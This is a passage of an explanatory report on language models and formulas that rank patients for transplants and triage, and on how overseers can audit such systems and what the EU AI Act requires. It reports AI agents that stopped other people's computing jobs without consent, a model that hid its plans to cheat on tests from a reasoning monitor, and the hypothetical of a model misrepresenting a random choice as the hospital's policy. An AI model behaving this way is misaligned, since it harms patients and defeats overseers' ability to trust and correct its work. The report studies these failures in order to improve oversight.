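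When the facts about a patient's urgency came in over several calls, a single coordinator using Claude Opus 5 succeeded 84.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the team. With GPT-5.6-sol, the rates were 92.6% and 56.9%. Missing information explains only part of the difference. For 57% of the patients whom the Opus 5 team failed in these cases, the agent responsible had every relevant fact when it last acted. It often offered a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. In effect, people with existing bookings came before people in urgent need, although nobody had adopted that principle.

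Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use information from any caller, and finish the booking before the call ended. These written instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% when one agent was put in charge as coordinator.

Giving patients' AI agents access to a shared transplant list could be risky. In an experiment where agents had to divide a computing budget, agents from several models stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. The group usually got more done in those runs, but that would do little for a patient whose place another patient's agent had taken. A transplant body could let agents submit facts and ask questions without letting them change the order. It also couldn't rely on giving a patient who wrongly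 lost a liver the next one, because the patient may not live that long.

### What developers ask of their models

A hospital that uses a commercial model also takes on instructions it didn't write. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a constitution it published in January 2026. The constitution distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude acts on, such as a business that deploys Claude, from third parties. In a ranking task, the hospital gives the instructions and the patients are third parties.

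Under the constitution, Claude should generally follow a business's reasonable instructions, but it should also care about the people those instructions affect. It should weigh how severe a harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and how directly Claude would cause it. The constitution compares Claude to a conscientious professional who follows an employer's policies within reasonable limits, raises objections openly, and doesn't harm third parties on the employer's behalf.

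The last part, taken literally, would rule out the whole task, as "do no harm" would, because the constitution doesn't set the kind of baseline a harm bound needs. A sensible reading is that Claude should avoid wrongful harm, as a human transplant coordinator should. On that reading, Claude could apply a published sickest-first policy, but it should object to the graduate rule or refuse to apply it.

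OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. The Spec tells models not to pursue goals of their own and asks them to treat similar cases consistently. A model that thinks an instruction is mistaken should state its concern but respect the final decision. A hospital's published policy would probably count as a developer's instruction. A model following the Spec would apply the sickest-first rule, and might even apply the graduate rule after objecting, unless one of OpenAI's rules on harm or discrimination prevented it.

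A rule that gives lower priority to recent heavy drinkers is a more realistic test, since it is contested but lawful in many places. Under both documents, a model should apparently apply such a rule and be open about any objection. Hosseini and colleagues didn't give their models a policy to follow, so their results don't show whether the models would do this. A hospital could find out by inventing pairs of patients for whom its policy and the model's usual preference give different answers. If the model openly refuses, a doctor can take over. But if it picks at random and presents the result as the policy's, the patient who should have come first suffers an execution error that is very hard to detect.

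### Can an explanation serve as the criterion?

A model can usually explain its choice, but the explanation can't serve as the hospital's missing criterion. Because it is written with the decision or after it, it doesn't commit anyone to treating the next patient the same way. The same problem arises when officials find a reason after they know who died.

If the explanation is accurate, it could still be useful evidence of what influenced the choice. Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning of models that held a patient highly responsible and then chose at random. In most of that reasoning, the models acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness. This is consistent with both the choice and the models' separate ratings of what is unfair.

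Other evidence is mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models justify an answer after the fact with reasons that didn't produce it. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. The low figure is encouraging, but the test mainly used factual comparisons, which don't involve sensitive reasons that a model might omit. A choice between patients may depend on income or race, which training strongly discourages models from mentioning.

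In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised written reasoning that openly planned to cheat, the model learned to hide its plans and still cheated often. If a company that sells triage software penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a patient's income, the model might still use income even though its reasoning no longer mentions it. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would think the problem was solved.

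An explanation is more useful when treated as a prediction that can be tested. If a model's explanation for choosing Ana is her blood results, the hospital can rerun the model with better results for her and see whether the choice changes. It can then restore her original results and change Ben's postcode, which should make no difference. An explanation that passes many such tests is good evidence about the model's priorities, though the hospital still has to decide whether it wants the model to have those priorities.

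### Decide, extract or check

A hospital can give a language model at least three different jobs, and each leaves a different amount for outsiders to check.

| The model's job | Who sets the criterion | Example of an error | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who comes first | Often nobody | The order changes with a patient's income | Repeat the decision with one fact changed |
| Extract facts for a fixed formula | The body that adopted the formula | A creatinine of 1.9 goes in as 1.0 | Compare the entry with the laboratory report |
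| Check a human decision | The body that wrote the rule | The model misses a skipped patient | Review a sample that includes unflagged decisions |

The best argument for letting the model decide is that fixed formulas are too crude. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney patients, and half didn't simply add up facts. Some, for example, counted a fact only above a certain threshold. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of some judgements. A fixed weighted sum would represent such people badly.

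But a model can be more complex than a weighted sum and still be readable. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), which builds on these interviews, uses models that first transform each fact, so that a tenth year of waiting can count for less than the first. These models predicted people's kidney choices accurately and showed how each fact affected the decision. Dickerson and colleagues trained language models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. The best language model predicted 76.7% of the new choices, while a simple decision tree, which a person can read as a series of questions, predicted 77.6%.

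The hospital could instead put its policy into the model's instructions. But ordinary software can apply an exact policy more reliably, and a vague policy leaves gaps that the model would again fill with its own unwritten priorities. Seventeen of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted caution and substantial human oversight, although 13 thought AI could be useful.

Extracting facts suits a language model better, because much of a patient's history is in letters and notes that a formula can't use. Mistakes can still be serious. For a patient with normal albumin, reading a creatinine of 1.9 as 1.0 would lower the MELD 3.0 score by about 7 points. But anyone with the file can find this error, and correcting it doesn't require a debate about who deserves a liver. The design works less well for facts that call for judgement. If the formula gives points for "good family support",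 a model that judges support differently for rich and poor patients will change the ranking even though the formula looks neutral.

When the model is used as a checker, people still make the first decision. Suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions break the rule, and the model catches 8 of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Staff would get about 58 warnings, and only about one in seven would be right. They might start to ignore the warnings, or trust the model so much that it decides in practice. Checking is still a reasonable first use, because a false warning takes up staff time and a missed error leaves the patient no worse off than without the model, as long as nobody relaxes other checks.

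Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, combine several of these ideas for a narrower question, which is when an organisation may take a kidney out of the normal sequence to avoid wasting it. Their system estimates the chance *p* that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. It gives a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, and a cost of *β* to skipping the list for a kidney that would have found a taker. Skipping then has the lower expected cost when

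*p* < 1 / (1 + *β*)

With *β* at 0.5, as in the main results, the cutoff is two-thirds, so a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would leave the sequence. With *β* at 1, the cutoff is one-half, so the same kidney would stay. A skipped patient can see which number to dispute.

The system acts only when the whole range of uncertainty around *p* falls on one side of the cutoff. It used explicit rules to decide on 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the other 6.5% for individual review. In the study, a more complex model stood in for the human reviewers, so the results don't show how well people would handle those cases.

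The language model in this design assesses rules, not individual patients. An agent based on GPT-6 compared 113 of the rules with published research and, for each one, proposed keeping it, reviewing it or considering the opposite action. Its advice can be wrong, but a transplant doctor can read both the rule and the research before the rule is used to allocate any kidney. That review should also cover the target variable. A kidney that the 150th patient would have accepted counts as hard to place here, even though it might never have gone to waste. In that case, the people skipped to save it would have lost their turn needlessly.

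## How can an overseer tell which kind of loss occurred?

When an organisation skips a patient to save a kidney that was not at risk of being wasted, the record looks the same as that of a justified skip. To tell the two apart, an overseer has to look at what the responsible body wanted and how its rule treats other patients.

Six questions cover most of what the overseer needs to know. They combine lessons from the transplant and triage cases and are not an established standard.

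| Question | Evidence it needs | What a "no" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Did the body write down its aim before deployment, and forecast who would lose and by how much? | Dated policy, minutes, a forecast for each group | Nobody can show that the loss was intended |
| Does the formula compute that aim? | The formula, run on invented patients | Specification error |
| Do the observed losses match the forecast? | Outcomes for each group | An error somewhere, or a change in the world |
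| Did this decision follow the rule? | Original records, software version, offers made | Execution error |
| Did a body with authority adopt the criterion, and is it lawful? | Statute, vote, legal review | Unacceptable loss |
| Can the person who lost obtain the reason and contest it? | Letters to patients, appeals and their results | Errors of any kind may go unnoticed |

These questions separate the four explanations for Ben's death. A rule that puts the sickest first can pass all of them. The graduate rule has a clear aim and a formula that computes it, so only the question of whether it is lawful reveals a problem. The model that predicts days in hospital fails when tested on invented patients, and checking Ben's own ranking reveals the lost blood test. One death can have several causes, so the overseer has reason to ask every question even after one gets a "no".

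The overseer can settle most of this before the system ranks any real patients. Only the comparison with the forecast and the check on individual decisions have to wait until after it does.

### A forecast that could turn out wrong

A written aim is most useful as evidence if it predates the losses, since officials can easily reconstruct an intention afterwards. Software can easily do this too. *Matching to incidents*, a page from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of cases in which AI did harm), describes how the company Trustible uses software to write a plausible purpose for each system involved, one "that could have been written prior to deployment". These purposes help other companies find incidents that resemble their own plans, but they are not evidence of what anybody intended.

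The forecast has to be specific enough that outcomes could prove it wrong. For a liver list, it might predict that people under 40 will receive between 12% and 16% of livers and that deaths on the list will fall by at least a tenth. No outcome could contradict a statement that some groups may do less well. A very wide range has the same fault. If the OPTN had forecast that people with type O blood would receive between 20% and 60% of lungs, the forecast would have looked successful despite their losses in 2023.

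A body that expects to be blamed for surprises has a reason to make its ranges wide. The overseer can ask it to justify the width, for example by showing how much the results varied across repeated runs of the same simulation.

### Purpose and forecast in 1,901 AI incidents

Companies that sell or use AI rarely forecast harm in a form that anyone could check. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors. The study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. In 1,901 of these, a company had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. A language model coded the incidents under written instructions, and its codes closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100.

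One label records whether the harm arose within the system's intended purpose or from misuse. The coder first states in a clause what the provider says the system is for. If people were using it for that, the harm is within purpose, even if errors, bias or bad design caused it. Harm from any other use counts as misuse, even if the system worked perfectly. In cases of misuse, the coder also notes whether the organisation running the system, a user or an outsider misused it. If the records don't show how people used the system, the coder marks the incident as unclear.

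The paper gives no totals for this label. The closest figure comes from a separate classification by type of risk, in which malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, because the records of such cases often name no company.

All four versions of Ben's death would count as within purpose, because the transplant body used the software to rank patients, as its makers intended. A doctor who reported false dialysis sessions would be misusing it. The label can therefore identify some execution errors, but it can't distinguish an intended loss from one caused by a wrong formula. Tagging incidents by intent doesn't make that distinction either. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* tags about half of reported incidents as intentionally caused, but the most common purpose it records is making deepfake videos. A fraudster who makes one intends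 to harm the victim, whereas a transplant board intends to apply a criterion.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that in 45% of the 1,901 incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand. In 50%, it named the risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. The reports covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

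Even the 45% is generous, because many of the warnings were very general. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering a chatbot that made things up. An overseer couldn't compare that sentence with any outcome, because it doesn't specify a group or a number. Companies write these reports for investors, so it's no surprise that they are too vague for a regulator to treat as forecasts of who will lose.

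### Patients who differ in one fact

An overseer can test whether a formula does what it is meant to do by changing one fact at a time about an invented patient. Before each change, the overseer writes down whether the formula's aim implies that the patient should move up or down the ranking. The same test can be used on a language model. Sarah Meredith tested the UK liver score this way by changing her age, and adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient would have exposed another fault before 2018.

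The test takes little computation. Changing each of the UK score's 22 facts to four other values, one fact at a time, for 200 invented patients takes 17,600 runs. Changing two facts at a time takes about 740,000, which an ordinary computer can still do quickly.

Interpreting the results is harder, because facts about people are correlated. Suppose the overseer changes a patient's sex from male to female in the MELD formula and leaves the creatinine alone. The score rises by 1.33 points. A woman with the same creatinine as a man usually has worse kidney function, so the two invented patients aren't equally ill, and the rise doesn't by itself show favouritism.

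The overseer can also make the opposite mistake. The model that predicts days in hospital doesn't use Ben's address, so changing only his address to a remote one leaves his score the same, and the model appears fair to remote patients. The overseer also has to reduce his past hospital days to what someone living there would probably have, which requires data on how distance affects admissions.

The overseer should also vary factors that matter to the aim but may be missing from the formula. For example, two patients who differ only in how long they would live after the fifth year get the same UK liver score. Comparing them reveals the five-year cap, but not whether the cap is a fault.

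### How soon the type O losses became detectable

The US lung score shows what it takes to compare losses with a forecast. Type O patients' share of transplants fell from 46.6% (646 of 1,387) in the six months before the launch to 39.0% (601 of 1,543) in the six months after. An overseer needs to know whether chance could explain a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The standard error measures how much a gap between two shares typically varies by chance:

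standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here *p* is the share across both periods (1,247 of 2,930, or 42.6%), and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of transplants in each period. The result is 1.83 percentage points. The observed gap is about 4.2 times that, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 30,000 comparisons.

Half the data would have been enough for a serious warning. With three months on each side of the launch and the same shares, the standard error would rise to 2.6 points, and the gap would be about 2.9 standard errors. Chance produces a gap that large about once in 300 comparisons. If the early months resembled the later ones, a reviewer could have found this evidence in June 2023, about three months before the OPTN changed the scale.

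Suppose that people with a rare condition make up 2% of recipients and suffer the same proportional loss, about 16%. Their share falls from 2.00% to 1.67%. Among 1,543 transplants, they would receive about 26 instead of 31, but chance alone often changes such a count by five or six. The table shows how long an overseer would have to wait to distinguish the loss from chance if transplants continued at the pace of those twelve months.

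| | Type O | A group of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants needed in each period for a gap of two standard errors | 340 | 13,500 |
| Time after launch to reach that number | 6 weeks | 4.6 years |
| Time for an 80% chance of seeing a gap that large | 12 weeks | 9 years |

Gathering the same evidence for the smaller group takes about 40 times as long, so the overseer would have to wait about 20 years to match what existed for type O patients after six months. These figures assume that the record from before the launch is as long as the record after it. A much longer earlier record would at best halve the wait.

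For small groups, testing a formula on invented patients is a better safeguard than outcome statistics. The formula treats a condition the same way whether it affects half the list or one person in a thousand, so the overseer can find the fault before anyone loses out.

An overseer also can't tell from a large gap alone what caused it. The type O share could have fallen because fewer people with type O blood joined the list, so the overseer should compare transplants per year of waiting as well as shares. The overseer can then rerun the simulation with the patients and donors who actually appeared. If the new forecast fits the outcomes, the population probably changed. If it doesn't, the fault could lie in the simulation, the software or the way hospitals responded. For lungs, the rerun would still have been too optimistic about type O patients, and checking individual simulated matches would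 have shown that the simulation gave lungs to people who couldn't safely receive them.

### False alarms

An overseer who checks many groups will find some gaps that are due to chance. At a threshold of two standard errors, a group that has lost nothing has about a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. With 20 independent groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and repeating the checks every month raises it further.

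To limit false alarms, a simple correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which for 20 groups raises the threshold to about three standard errors. The type O result easily exceeds that threshold after six months but falls just short after three. The correction also makes small groups wait longer, and the group of 2% would now need more than ten years of data instead of 4.6.

Naming the important groups in the forecast reduces the problem. Type O patients' share of lungs was an obvious thing to check, so it would be odd to hold that result to the standard for 20 unplanned comparisons. If a gap appears in a group that nobody had considered, the overseer can run the formula on invented patients from that group or check whether the gap persists over the next six months. It also makes sense to use a low threshold for starting an inquiry, which takes little effort, and a higher one for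 changing the policy, which moves other patients down the list.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody can check every part of a forecast about one person. We can't learn how long Ben would have lived with the liver if he doesn't get it, or how long he could have waited if he does.

Statisticians face the same problem when they assess donor organs. Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, studied livers offered between 2016 and 2020. In the records they used to build their models, surgeons transplanted 78% of livers from donors who had suffered brain-stem death and 31% of those from donors whose hearts had stopped. Earlier measures of risk were based only on transplanted livers, and how the others would have performed "will always be unknown".

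Mehew and colleagues therefore predicted whether surgeons would use a liver at all, which can be observed. Anyone can check that prediction, but it measures what surgeons believe about a liver. If surgeons always refuse a type of liver that would work, the index will rate that type as likely to go unused, and their refusals will confirm the rating. No patient will receive such a liver and survive to show that the surgeons were wrong. A ranking that never gives livers to some type of patient can go uncorrected for the same reason.

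A lottery can supply some of the missing evidence. If a transplant agency draws lots among patients whose scores are nearly equal, the winners and losers differ only by chance, so comparing how long they live shows how much life the new livers added. This works only for patients near the top of the list, and the forecast of how much a transplant would help those far below remains an extrapolation.

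### Checking a single decision

A family who asks about one death needs to know whether the hospital followed the rule that day. The transplant body can answer only if it kept the facts as they stood at the time, the software version, the ranked list, and each offer with the reason for any refusal. With these records, an overseer can automatically rerun every decision and compare the result with the recorded ranking.

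This would have found the names missing from British liver lists in September 2019, but not the false dialysis reports in Germany, because software can rank patients correctly according to false data. To find false entries, inspectors have to compare them with the hospital's own records, which is slow, so they usually check a sample. If 1% of entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If 0.1% are false, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Inspectors can do better by concentrating on patients whose scores jumped shortly before they received an organ, since that is where falsifying a record brings the most benefit.

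### A correct forecast as an excuse

Suppose the people who wrote the graduate rule forecast that people without degrees would receive 40% fewer livers, and this happens. The forecast was accurate, the formula worked and the loss was intended, but none of this is a reason for anyone to accept the loss. The published forecast warned people without degrees, but they never agreed to the rule.

The overseer therefore has to ask whether the body that adopted the criterion had the authority to do so, and whether the criterion itself is lawful. Germany's triage law was invalid because the federal parliament had no power to pass it, whereas a body with full authority can adopt a criterion that disability law forbids. A criterion that passes both tests can still be unjust, so people may still dispute it on moral grounds.

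A forecast is more useful in that argument if the body also publishes the plans it rejected. If a rejected plan would have saved nearly as many people with half the loss to remote patients, the forecast becomes evidence against the body, because it shows that the body expected the loss and could have avoided half of it. Without that comparison, officials may treat a predicted loss as a target and report a fall of 14 points as good news because they had expected 15.

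The person who lost also needs a specific explanation to contest, because "the system ranked another patient higher" is true of every loss. A useful letter would tell Ben that his score was 24 and the recipient's was 31, that two blood results accounted for most of the difference, and which of his own results the hospital had used. A patient with days to live needs this explanation quickly, and a family or charity should be able to continue the challenge if the patient dies. Appeals also help the overseer, since a cluster of complaints from people with the same rare condition may arrive years before the problem is detectable in the statistics.

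### What the EU AI Act requires and when

The EU's AI Act makes some of these checks legal duties, but most of those duties don't apply yet. The Act's main obligations cover "high-risk" systems, which include those with a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. The European Commission's examples include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and software that decides who gets a limited supply of home-care hours. A public body's liver transplant list resembles the home-care case and would probably qualify too, if it runs on AI. A fixed formula such as MELD may not count as AI, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules defined by people.

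The limits matter for hospitals that use a language model for a smaller task. In the Commission's examples, software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt, provided the official must review the relevant information in the reports.

RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that some triage tools may also be medical devices. That can make them high-risk by a second route, which covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Their makers then have duties under both the AI Act and medical device law, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission offers draft guidance on risk classification* (2026). The draft guidelines date from May 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

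The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. The main dates are now:

| What applies | Date |
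|---|---|
| The right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for Annex III systems, including emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. This could discourage repairs. A private hospital that finds a fault in its triage software in 2028 might prefer a small patch to a proper redesign, because the redesign would bring the system under the Act.

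Impact assessments come closest to a forecast of losses. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry one out before they first use most Annex III systems. This duty now begins on 2 December 2027. They must state which groups the system is likely to affect, which specific harms those groups may suffer, and what the organisation will do if the harms occur. The article doesn't require numbers, so an organisation could probably comply by writing that older patients may receive lower priority, which an overseer couldn't test against outcomes. Outsiders can't rely on incident reports instead, because providers must report serious incidents to the authorities but needn't tell the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out.

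The amending law makes group comparisons easier in one respect. An overseer can't find a racial gap if nobody is allowed to record race. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises it.

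Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must significantly affect the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part. This includes most decisions about scarce goods, since a surgeon or official is nearly always involved.

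The postponement didn't change this article's starting date. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the Act's general starting date still applies except where a provision has its own date. Formally, then, patients have had the right since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a hospital could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. The exemption for older systems may postpone the right further.

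When the right does apply, it entitles the patient to an explanation but not to a new decision. A patient can complain to the supervising authority, which can investigate the system but cannot provide a liver. Article 86 also sets no deadline for the explanation, and a patient like Ana may have only weeks to live.
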